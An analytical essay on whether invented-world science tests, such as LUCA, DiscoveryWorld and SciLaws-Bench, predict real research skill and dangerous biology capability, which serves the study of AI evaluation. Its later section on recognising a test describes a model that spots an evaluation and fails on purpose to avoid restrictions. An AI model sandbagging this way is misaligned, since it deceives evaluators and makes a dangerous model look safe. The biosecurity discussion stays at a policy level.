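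### Searching for hypotheses and experiments

Klahr and Dunbar (1988), in *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning*, taught people to use an electronic device and then asked them to discover what an unfamiliar function did. Dunbar and Klahr (1988), in *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes*, describe the device as a toy robot tank that follows a list of instructions. The participants were 20 university students with some programming experience, and the unfamiliar function was the tank's "repeat" key. When the user presses the key and enters a number, N, the tank repeats the last N instructions once.

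None of the 20 participants started with the right idea. Seventeen assumed that N was the number of repetitions, probably because the numbers after the other keys work in a similar way. Nineteen eventually found the rule, and participants wrote an average of about 18 programs each.

Dunbar and Klahr describe discovery as two connected searches, one through possible hypotheses and one through possible experiments. Suppose a program tells the tank to move, fire, turn and then repeat with N = 2. If N counts repetitions of the last step, the tank turns three times. If N counts repetitions of the whole program, it does all three steps three times. Under the true rule, the tank repeats the last N steps once, so it moves, fires, turns, fires and turns. A one-step program with N = 1 is almost useless as a test, because the tank does that step twice under nearly every hypothesis.

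Thirteen of the students found the right idea by running a revealing experiment of this sort. The other seven worked out a new kind of rule from the results they already had. Dunbar and Klahr then asked ten more adults to list possible rules before running any experiments, and five thought of the correct one. The other five found it only after a revealing experiment.

Of 22 children aged 8 to 11 who tried the original task, only two found the rule, although 14 were certain they had. This is some evidence for construct validity, since adults should be better at discovery than children. But adults are better at many things, so this result doesn't show that the task measures scientific reasoning in particular.

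In the tasks with moving particles, GPT-5.5's most common weakness was in searching for hypotheses, and Claude's was in searching for experiments.

In 1993, Dunbar used a task closer to real science, modelled on Jacques Monod and François Jacob's discovery of how genes are controlled. As Garavan and colleagues describe it, he first led 20 people to expect that genes switch other genes on, but the genes they had to discover inhibit others. Thirteen still held the wrong theory at the end, and three more kept part of it. Those who succeeded made it their goal to explain the unexpected results, while the others stretched the old theory to fit those results.

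### Experts outside their own field

Schunn and Anderson tested which skills carry over by comparing experts inside and outside their field. They recruited four psychologists who studied memory, six who studied social behaviour or child development, and 30 undergraduates. The two groups of psychologists had similar publication records, except on memory. The researchers split the undergraduates into a stronger and a weaker group by score on a mathematics admissions test.

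The participants had to explain why people remember things better when they spread out their study sessions. One theory was that each session links the memory to a slightly different situation, so one is more likely to resemble the test. The other was that the mind uses the gaps between sessions to estimate how long it will need the memory. Participants had up to 40 minutes to run experiments in a simulated laboratory, where they could change six variables, including the gap between sessions and the delay before the test. A mathematical model of memory generated the results of these experiments.

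The table shows percentages for each group.

| Behaviour | Memory researchers | Other psychologists | Stronger undergraduates | Weaker undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the theories when designing experiments | 100 | 100 | 64 | 6 |
| Broke general rules for choosing values (average) | 0 | 0 | 38 | 33 |
| Judged at least one theory by opinion alone | 0 | 0 | 39 | 33 |
| Ran an experiment with uniformly very high or very low memory scores | 0 | 17 | 14 | 25 |
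| Correctly described the variables' effects (average) | 94 | 82 | 78 | 73 |

Psychologists used the skills in the first three rows whether or not they studied memory. They designed experiments to test the theories, chose values far enough apart to show an effect and used the results as evidence. Both groups of psychologists were also equally good at noticing when the effect of one variable depended on another. The undergraduates often missed these combined effects or reported ones that didn't exist.

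Other skills depended on knowing the field. The memory researchers knew that results often change with the type of memory test, so they varied it more often than the other psychologists did. They also always chose study gaps and test delays of similar length, which mattered for one of the theories. All four memory researchers correctly rejected the theory about changing situations, but far fewer of the other participants did.

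The expert groups were very small, and the 17% in the table represents one person. Schunn and Anderson treated differences between groups as worth noting at P < 0.2, a much looser threshold than the usual 0.05. All the experts were psychologists, so the study can't show whether their general skills would help them in chemistry.

Schunn and Anderson also summarise two earlier comparisons. In a 1993 study by Schraagen, psychologists designed an experiment to find out what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola. Specialists in the senses and other experienced psychologists worked in similarly systematic ways, but the specialists' designs were much better. The others' were logical but unlikely to work in practice. In a 1983 study by Voss and colleagues, chemists did no better than students when asked how to increase Soviet crop production. The chemists may have had useful skills but lacked the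 knowledge to apply them.

In an invented world, every test-taker works outside their field. The test may therefore measure general skills well, but it can't show whether someone would choose a workable design in a real laboratory. People usually learn general methods and knowledge of a field together, but a language model may have read most of a field's literature and still choose experiments badly. Its knowledge is therefore a poor guide to its skill at experimenting, and the reverse may also be true.

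### Scientists and models in DiscoveryWorld

In *DISCOVERYWORLD*, Jansen, Côté and colleagues (2024) tested scientists and AI agents in the same simulated world. It has 120 tasks in eight subjects, many with an invented setting such as Planet X. In one task, the player has to find out why colonists sometimes fall ill after eating local food, and in another, which combinations of nutrients plants need. The world is simplified but keeps realistic rules, because Jansen and colleagues wanted background knowledge to be useful. This makes the tasks more like ordinary research, but a good score could come partly from recall.

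Eleven scientists with a master's degree or doctorate in a natural science attempted 16 tasks of medium or high difficulty. On average, they completed 66% of the tasks and found 55% of the knowledge needed to explain the results. Three AI agents, all using GPT-4o, attempted the same kinds of task, and none completed more than about 18% or found more than about 14% of the knowledge. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and current agents may do much better.

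Some of the agents' failures may have had little to do with science. Jansen and colleagues also tested them on simple everyday actions, such as picking up an object or using an instrument. The agent that completed the most discovery tasks passed 60% of these tests overall, but only 20% of those that involved moving through doors. The researchers let agents jump to important places, which should have reduced this problem but may not have removed it.

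Completing a task didn't always require an explanation. In a task about tuning a reactor, some scientists tried every frequency instead of working out how the frequency depended on a crystal's properties. The best agent completed 60% of the medium plant tasks without correctly stating any of the rules. Similarly, models in LUCA often restored an organism's health without finding the fault.

The scientists' scores show that the tasks are difficult but possible. They don't show that better scientists score higher, because everyone who took the test was a scientist and the results don't compare scores with the quality of each person's research. Jansen and colleagues also chose people who were comfortable with computer games. Testing people from other professions who were equally comfortable with games would help show whether scientific training made a difference.

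### Two correlations in SciLaws-Bench

*On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, the abstract of a 2025 NeurIPS conference talk, says that AI systems have beaten people on many tests of humanlike abilities but still struggle with real tasks that require those abilities.

SciLaws-Bench allows a closer comparison, because each problem has a version with real data and one with an altered law. Huang and colleagues measured how well the models' formulas fitted the real data and how much of the altered laws the models recovered. Across the 14 models, the average scores on these two measures had a correlation of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. The figure is the same without GPT-4o-mini, which scored much lower than the others on both versions. With only 14 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.94, and the uncertainty is probably greater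 than that because several models come from the same company.

Huang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) across problems between how well GPT-6 fitted the real data and how well it recovered the altered law. For the rise of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, GPT-5.5 fitted the real data better than the published formula but recovered only the general trend of the altered law. For the bending of light by materials, it fitted the real data worse than the published formula but recovered the whole altered law.

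General ability could produce the correlation of 0.83 even if the two versions share no specific skill. Some models may be better at writing programs and following long instructions, which would help them on both versions. If each set of scores correlates at 0.91 with general ability and nothing else connects them, they will correlate with each other at 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.83. Students' marks in history and chemistry can rise together for a similar reason, even though a history essay doesn't test chemistry. Both versions in SciLaws-Bench also use the same programming tools and 30-turn limit, which is another reason a model might do well or badly on both.

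The correlation of 0.06 depends on whether the same problems are difficult in both versions, so it doesn't prove that the versions require different skills either. Beating the published formula on real data is hard when that formula is already very good, whereas recovering an altered law is hard when the new term has little effect on the measurements. Even if a model used the same skill in both versions, there is no reason to expect the same problems to be hard in both.

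Chance may also have lowered the correlation, because GPT-6 attempted each version of a problem only once. If half of the variation in each set of scores were due to chance, the observed correlation of 0.06 would be half the true one, which would still be small at about 0.12. But the 95% confidence interval for the observed correlation runs from about −0.12 to 0.24, so under the same assumption the true correlation could be nearly 0.5.

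Comparing successive models suggests more directly that progress may not carry over. GPT-6 scored 14.2 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5 on altered laws, but only 1.2 points higher on fit to real data. Huang and colleagues' statistical comparison supports the improvement on altered laws but doesn't establish one on real data. The two scores use different scales and come from only one pair of models, so they don't show that improvement in an invented world has no practical benefit.

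A formula can fit real data well and still be scientifically invalid. Huang and colleagues also checked whether each formula respected the scientific requirements in the literature. When two models' formulas for the same problem fitted the data differently, the better-fitting one was also more scientifically valid 53.6% of the time, counting ties in validity as half, compared with 50% for a random choice. In a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula included a peak that doesn't exist.

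Choosing among one's own ideas is one skill that might matter in both settings. On some of the real-data problems, Huang and colleagues scored every formula a model tried, along with the one it submitted. GPT-5.4-mini's best formula beat its final answer by an average of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. A tester could measure the same skill in an invented world by checking how often a model tries the true law but submits another.

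### A direct test of prediction

None of these studies directly tests whether scores in an invented world predict success in real research. SciLaws-Bench comes closest, but it tests finding a formula for existing data, which is only one part of research. Scientists also have to choose a worthwhile question, collect reliable data and decide what to do when an experiment fails.

A direct test would give a varied group of models the invented-world tasks and ordinary tests of programming and scientific knowledge. Researchers would then give the same models real problems that laboratories had solved but not yet published, so that the models couldn't recall the results. Scientists who didn't know the earlier scores would judge the models' experiments and conclusions, and laboratories would carry out some of the proposed experiments. The researchers could then check whether the invented-world scores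 helped predict performance on the real problems better than the programming and knowledge scores did alone.

Such a study would need about 85 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a remaining correlation of 0.3. With 14 models, it would have the same chance only if the correlation were about 0.7. Closely related models would add less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

The same scores could help test construct validity through factor analysis, which identifies groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together. If the invented-world tasks formed a group with real experimental problems but not with programming tests, they would probably be measuring something specific to science. If a single general factor explained nearly all the scores, there would be little evidence for a separate skill.

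Researchers could also test transfer by training one copy of a model on invented worlds and another on an equal amount of programming, then comparing them on real research problems. If the copy trained on invented worlds did better, that would show that some of the skill carried over. If the copies did equally well, scores on invented-world tasks might still predict research performance, even if practising the tasks doesn't improve it.

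## What can such a test say about hazardous science?

A high score in an invented world suggests that a model can investigate an unfamiliar problem, one of several abilities a hazardous project would need. A low score is weaker evidence of safety, because the model might still help with work that others have already documented.

### What a hazardous project demands

Hazardous science makes much the same demands as other science. For *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues asked practising life scientists what they do most often and grouped the answers into seven types of work, including handling evidence, analysing data, designing experiments and troubleshooting. Laboratory work also requires hands-on skill, which a written test can't measure. The table lists six demands and shows how far an invented world tests each.

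| Demand | What it involves | In an invented world |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Knowing what earlier work has established | Not tested, by design |
| Choice of approach | Picking a method that suits the time, skills and equipment available | Barely tested, because the designer decides which actions are possible |
| Experimental design | Choosing experiments that can separate rival explanations | Tested |
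| Reading of results | Telling a real effect from noise or a mistake | Tested, usually with cleaner data than a laboratory produces |
| Troubleshooting | Finding out why a step failed and correcting it | Partly tested |
| Hands-on skill | Handling materials and equipment reliably | Not tested |

Such a test only partly covers troubleshooting because the model's own tools usually work. In LUCA, a model has to find a hidden fault in the organism, but its command to block a gene always works. In a laboratory, the intervention or the measuring instrument may be at fault. Gogleva and colleagues also point out that each LUCA investigation is a single session, so a model never returns to the same organism with a new plan. A designer could add a faulty instrument, but the model still wouldn't need to know how real instruments fail.

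### How much troubleshooting depends on knowledge

Suppose a student mixes an enzyme with the substance it should convert, and nothing happens. The student can repeat the reaction with a batch of enzyme that worked last week. If the old batch still works, the new one is probably at fault. This comparison requires almost no knowledge of enzymes, and the same logic would work in an invented world. But a student who knows that warmth can ruin enzymes might first ask whether someone left the new batch out of the refrigerator, and find the fault in a minute.

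One view is that evaluators most need to measure a model's ability to solve new problems. Developers can filter hazardous facts out of the training data, but a user may be able to look up those facts and give them to the model. The problem-solving ability would remain after filtering, and a test set in an invented world measures it separately from stored facts.

The best evidence for this view is that models with plenty of knowledge still fail. No fact about real biology could tell the models in LUCA which invented gene was stuck. According to *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, their diagnoses were right 71% of the time when they had pushed the faulty gene or signal both up and down, but only 4% of the time when they had pushed it one way. Biologists use the same strategy on real genes. Running more experiments made no clear difference. Across all seven models together, diagnoses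 were right 26% of the time when a model ran more experiments than was typical for it, and 29% when it ran fewer. (These figures are as provisional as the other LUCA results.)

*Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,260 questions about real science that one of two OpenAI models got wrong when it reasoned briefly but right when it reasoned for longer. People who read a sample of the wrong answers attributed 90% of them to poor reasoning rather than missing knowledge. However, selecting questions this way makes that result likely, because a model that gets a question right after reasoning for longer probably already knew the necessary facts.

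The other view is that real troubleshooting mostly consists of questions like the one about the refrigerator, so a test that removes the knowledge no longer measures the skill. The best evidence for this comes from the same study, in which Li and colleagues gave ordinary models short lists of relevant facts extracted from other models' written reasoning. With these lists, the ordinary models could outperform versions trained for reasoning by at least 10%. The researchers conclude that finding the right knowledge in memory is a major bottleneck.

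Besides filling gaps in the models' knowledge, the lists showed which facts mattered, because another model had already selected them. Li and colleagues found that such lists could help even when the model already knew everything on them, so remembering the right fact when it is needed seems to be a separate skill. An invented world barely tests this skill, because the model gets everything specific to the problem from the instructions or from experiments. The psychologists who designed experiments outside their specialty had a similar difficulty. They reasoned well but didn't know which variables were worth changing.

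The second view seems stronger for faults that specialists have seen many times, and the first for faults that are new to everyone. Someone repeating published work would mostly meet familiar faults, so a test set in an invented world would measure a model's usefulness to that person less well than its usefulness to someone attempting something new.

### Tests that keep the real content

Some tests let models use their knowledge of real science but ask about findings too recent for them to recall. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called DBench-Bio, which has about 8,000 questions that a language model generated from the abstracts of biology papers from December 2025 and January 2026. Reasoning models that scored above 90% on textbook biology did poorly on these questions. Gemini 3 Flash led on the textbook questions but did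 less well on the new findings.

Many of these answers are impossible to derive, so the low scores may not show, as Yang and colleagues think, that models are bad at deriving new knowledge. One question asks how melatonin reduces inflammation in a type of brain cell. The expected answer lists the changes in genes and proteins that one study measured, but the question includes no data from which to work them out. The model gave a plausible textbook explanation instead. The test also doesn't fully rule out recall, because authors often post a paper online months before a journal publishes it.

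*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues) gives the model more information. Each of its 405 questions describes a real experiment published after March 2025 and asks for the result. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time and human experts about 20%, which suggests that many of the results may be unpredictable. The experts could tell which results they could predict, since they were right about 80% of the time on questions they considered answerable without running the experiment and about 5% of the time on those they didn't. The models were right only about 20% of the time even when they were very confident, so a novice couldn't use a model's confidence to tell good advice from bad.

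Missing facts were not the main problem in SciPredict. Background notes written by experts raised accuracy by only about 3% on average, and notes the models wrote themselves usually lowered it. But nearly every model did worse when the researchers stripped the experts' notes of facts it already knew. This supports Li and colleagues' finding that models benefit from reminders.

Tests based on recent findings go out of date, because later models may have read the papers. Yang and colleagues plan to replace their questions every month. Experts can also write new problems. For LifeSciBench, 173 scientists wrote 750 tasks, each with a detailed marking scheme, and a model passes a task if it earns at least 70% of the points. OpenAI's specialised model GPT-Rosalind passed 36.1% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 25.7%. Both models could search the internet freely and still failed most tasks, which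 shows that access to facts is not enough. However, OpenAI both ran the test and built the model that scored highest.

GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks, but 28.1% of those with files or web links. All the models also had trouble when an answer had to be exact, such as a genetic sequence. LUCA reports its results as a few clean numbers, so it wouldn't reveal a weakness in extracting evidence from messy files.

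OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes a test of 129 problems from areas such as genetics and medicine. A program simulates the data, so the answers aren't in any paper, but knowledge of real biology still helps. One reviewer mentions a problem that requires knowing about a typical bias in ancient DNA, where chemical damage can look like a mutation.

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of the problems, or 31.5% in a more expensive mode. The same reviewer thought that most models failed because they overlooked irregularities in the data, such as swapped ancestry labels, and weren't cautious enough. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that a lack of careful checking was a bigger problem than a lack of knowledge, even though the test rewards both checking and knowledge.

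### A laboratory trial with novices

None of these tests involves a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied whether language models help beginners with practical work. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet and leading language models (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on virology work, ranging from measuring small volumes of liquid to producing a harmless virus.

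The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five without them (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, respectively. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about a quarter of the success rate without language models to 2.6 times that rate.

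Other results were more favourable to the models. In the group with language models, 68.8% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others (P = 0.059), and they did so about six days earlier. They also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. An analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that language models made success about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is less reliable than a planned one.

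The trial gives some support to both views of troubleshooting. The models were good at giving step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, which required exact knowledge as well as analysis. Hands-on skill mattered too, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. But for growing cells, the need for hands-on skill was less of an obstacle than the researchers had expected, and more than half of the people without language models succeeded.

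The trial can't show whether scores in invented worlds predict practical help. It compared participants who could switch freely between models with participants who had none. It also measured what a beginner could do with a model, whereas an invented world measures what the model can do alone. These can differ because a model may reason well but explain its reasoning badly, or a beginner may not know what to ask.

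Hong and colleagues also caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The models date from mid-2025 and are several generations old. More experienced users, or users with better tools, might get more out of them. On the other hand, the trial provided a working laboratory and materials, and it didn't require participants to combine the tasks into a complete project.

### Why a low score is only partly reassuring

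Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, meaning that it could materially help someone cause serious harm. The evaluator gives it an invented-world test that 90% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones would pass. Some safe models pass because they are good at experiments but lack other things that a hazardous project needs. (All of these figures are made up for illustration.)

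Among 1,000 such models, 300 would be dangerous and 700 safe. Of these, 30 dangerous models and 420 safe ones would fail the test. Only 30 of the 450 models that fail are dangerous, so failing the test lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 30% to about 7%.

Now suppose that half of the dangerous models are useful to an attacker mainly because of what they remember, and only 10% of these pass the test. The other half reason well, and 90% of them pass. In total, 150 dangerous models fail. The same 420 safe models fail, so 150 of the 570 failures are dangerous. A failed test now lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 30% to about 26%.

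The test is equally hard in both cases, and safe models do equally well on it. The low score is less reassuring in the second case because a model there can be dangerous without the ability the test measures. Of the 150 dangerous models that fail, 135 rely on recall. Passing the test would also be weak evidence of danger in this case, raising its probability from 30% to about 35%.

Adding a test of knowledge would catch more of the dangerous models. Suppose 90% of the dangerous models that rely on recall pass it, along with half of those that reason well and 40% of the safe models, and that within each group the results of the two tests are independent. About 21 dangerous models and 252 safe ones would then fail both tests, so about 8% of the models that fail both would be dangerous. But false alarms would rise from 40% of safe models with the invented-world test alone to 64%, the share that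 would pass at least one of the two tests.

The share of dangerous models that rely on recall probably depends on the type of danger. In its assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical or biological weapons, but not novel ones. Recall may help a lot with known weapons, so a low score in an invented world is more reassuring about novel ones. Even with novel weapons, an attacker might not need to understand why something works. Models in LUCA often restored an organism's health after diagnosing the wrong fault.

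A model may also fail because the evaluator didn't bring out its full ability. *Safety Cases* (2024) points out that developers can show a model has a dangerous capability by having it complete suitable test tasks. To argue that it lacks the capability, they should also show that it still fails after extra training on those tasks. A generator such as LUCA would make this check fairly easy, because developers could train the model on one set of organisms and test it on another.

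Any argument that a model is safe because it failed a test also depends on how closely the test resembles the real task. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which applies this kind of argument to cyberattacks, requires test tasks that accurately reflect real-world conditions, but tasks set in an invented world are designed to depart from those conditions.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that safe substitute tasks don't always predict real outcomes. It suggests checking that a substitute predicts performance on similar tasks, for example by explaining more than 25% of the variation in new data, before using it to draw conclusions about less similar ones. None of the invented worlds described so far has passed such a check for hazardous work.

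### Refusals, publication and recognising a test

Models often refuse questions about hazardous biology. If the evaluator marks a refusal as a wrong answer, the score mixes unwillingness with inability. The reason for a refusal can be unclear even in harmless research. One model in DBench-Bio replied that it hadn't learned how to answer the question. Yang and colleagues say this could reflect missing knowledge or a safety measure. Hong and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using models without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests.

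A model has little reason to refuse questions about invented organisms, so it may well refuse them less often than questions about real ones. None of these studies measured this. A filter that reacts to words such as "virus" might still block a question about an invented virus.

Invented worlds are also easier to publish. Gogleva and colleagues released LUCA's code, and a reviewer has found the scoring error in it. OpenAI has fully released only 10 of GeneBench-Pro's 129 problems. Liu and colleagues left out or restricted some LifeSciBench content because spreading it could create biological risks, so outsiders can't check all of that test.

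A model may easily recognise an artificial task as a test. LUCA's instructions tell the model that it is studying a synthetic organism, that every name is invented and that its knowledge of biology is irrelevant. A model that realises it is being tested might try harder than usual, or it might do badly on purpose, for instance if it expects a high score to lead to restrictions. Deliberate failure is the greater concern because it would make a dangerous model look safe.

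The LUCA studies didn't measure whether models recognised the test or changed their behaviour because of it. Scores were about the same with real gene names, but the rest of the task still looked artificial. Models can also recognise tests with real content, especially multiple-choice ones. The extra training that *Safety Cases* recommends may help reveal deliberate failure, because a model hiding an ability might improve unusually quickly.

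### What evaluators use now

Most available descriptions of dangerous-capability evaluations involve real biology. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), for example, uses three existing collections of biology questions, including WMDP's, and measures both what models know and how often they refuse. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that questions like WMDP's don't test whether a model can plan and carry out several steps with tools. An invented world could fill part of this gap, since models in LUCA have to plan and use tools over several steps.

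Evaluators already have other ways to test more than recall. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes open-ended questions that people mark, and trials that measure how much an AI system helps a person with a difficult or dangerous task. It describes these trials as most useful when other tests can't show how much a model would help different kinds of attacker.

Anthropic's safety report on one of its Claude models lists tests of virology, bioinformatics and "creative biology", along with attempts by outside experts to draw out dangerous help. Its report on another model lists a trial of how much the model helps people with creative biology. None of the titles mentions an invented world, though the tests could still involve one.

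A limited search found no developer or government institute that uses invented worlds in its dangerous-capability evaluations. The search didn't cover the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google or the British and American government institutes that test AI models, so this is weak evidence that none does. The closest public example is from ARIA, the British funding agency, whose "parallel universes" test how well AI systems do science rather than how dangerous they are.
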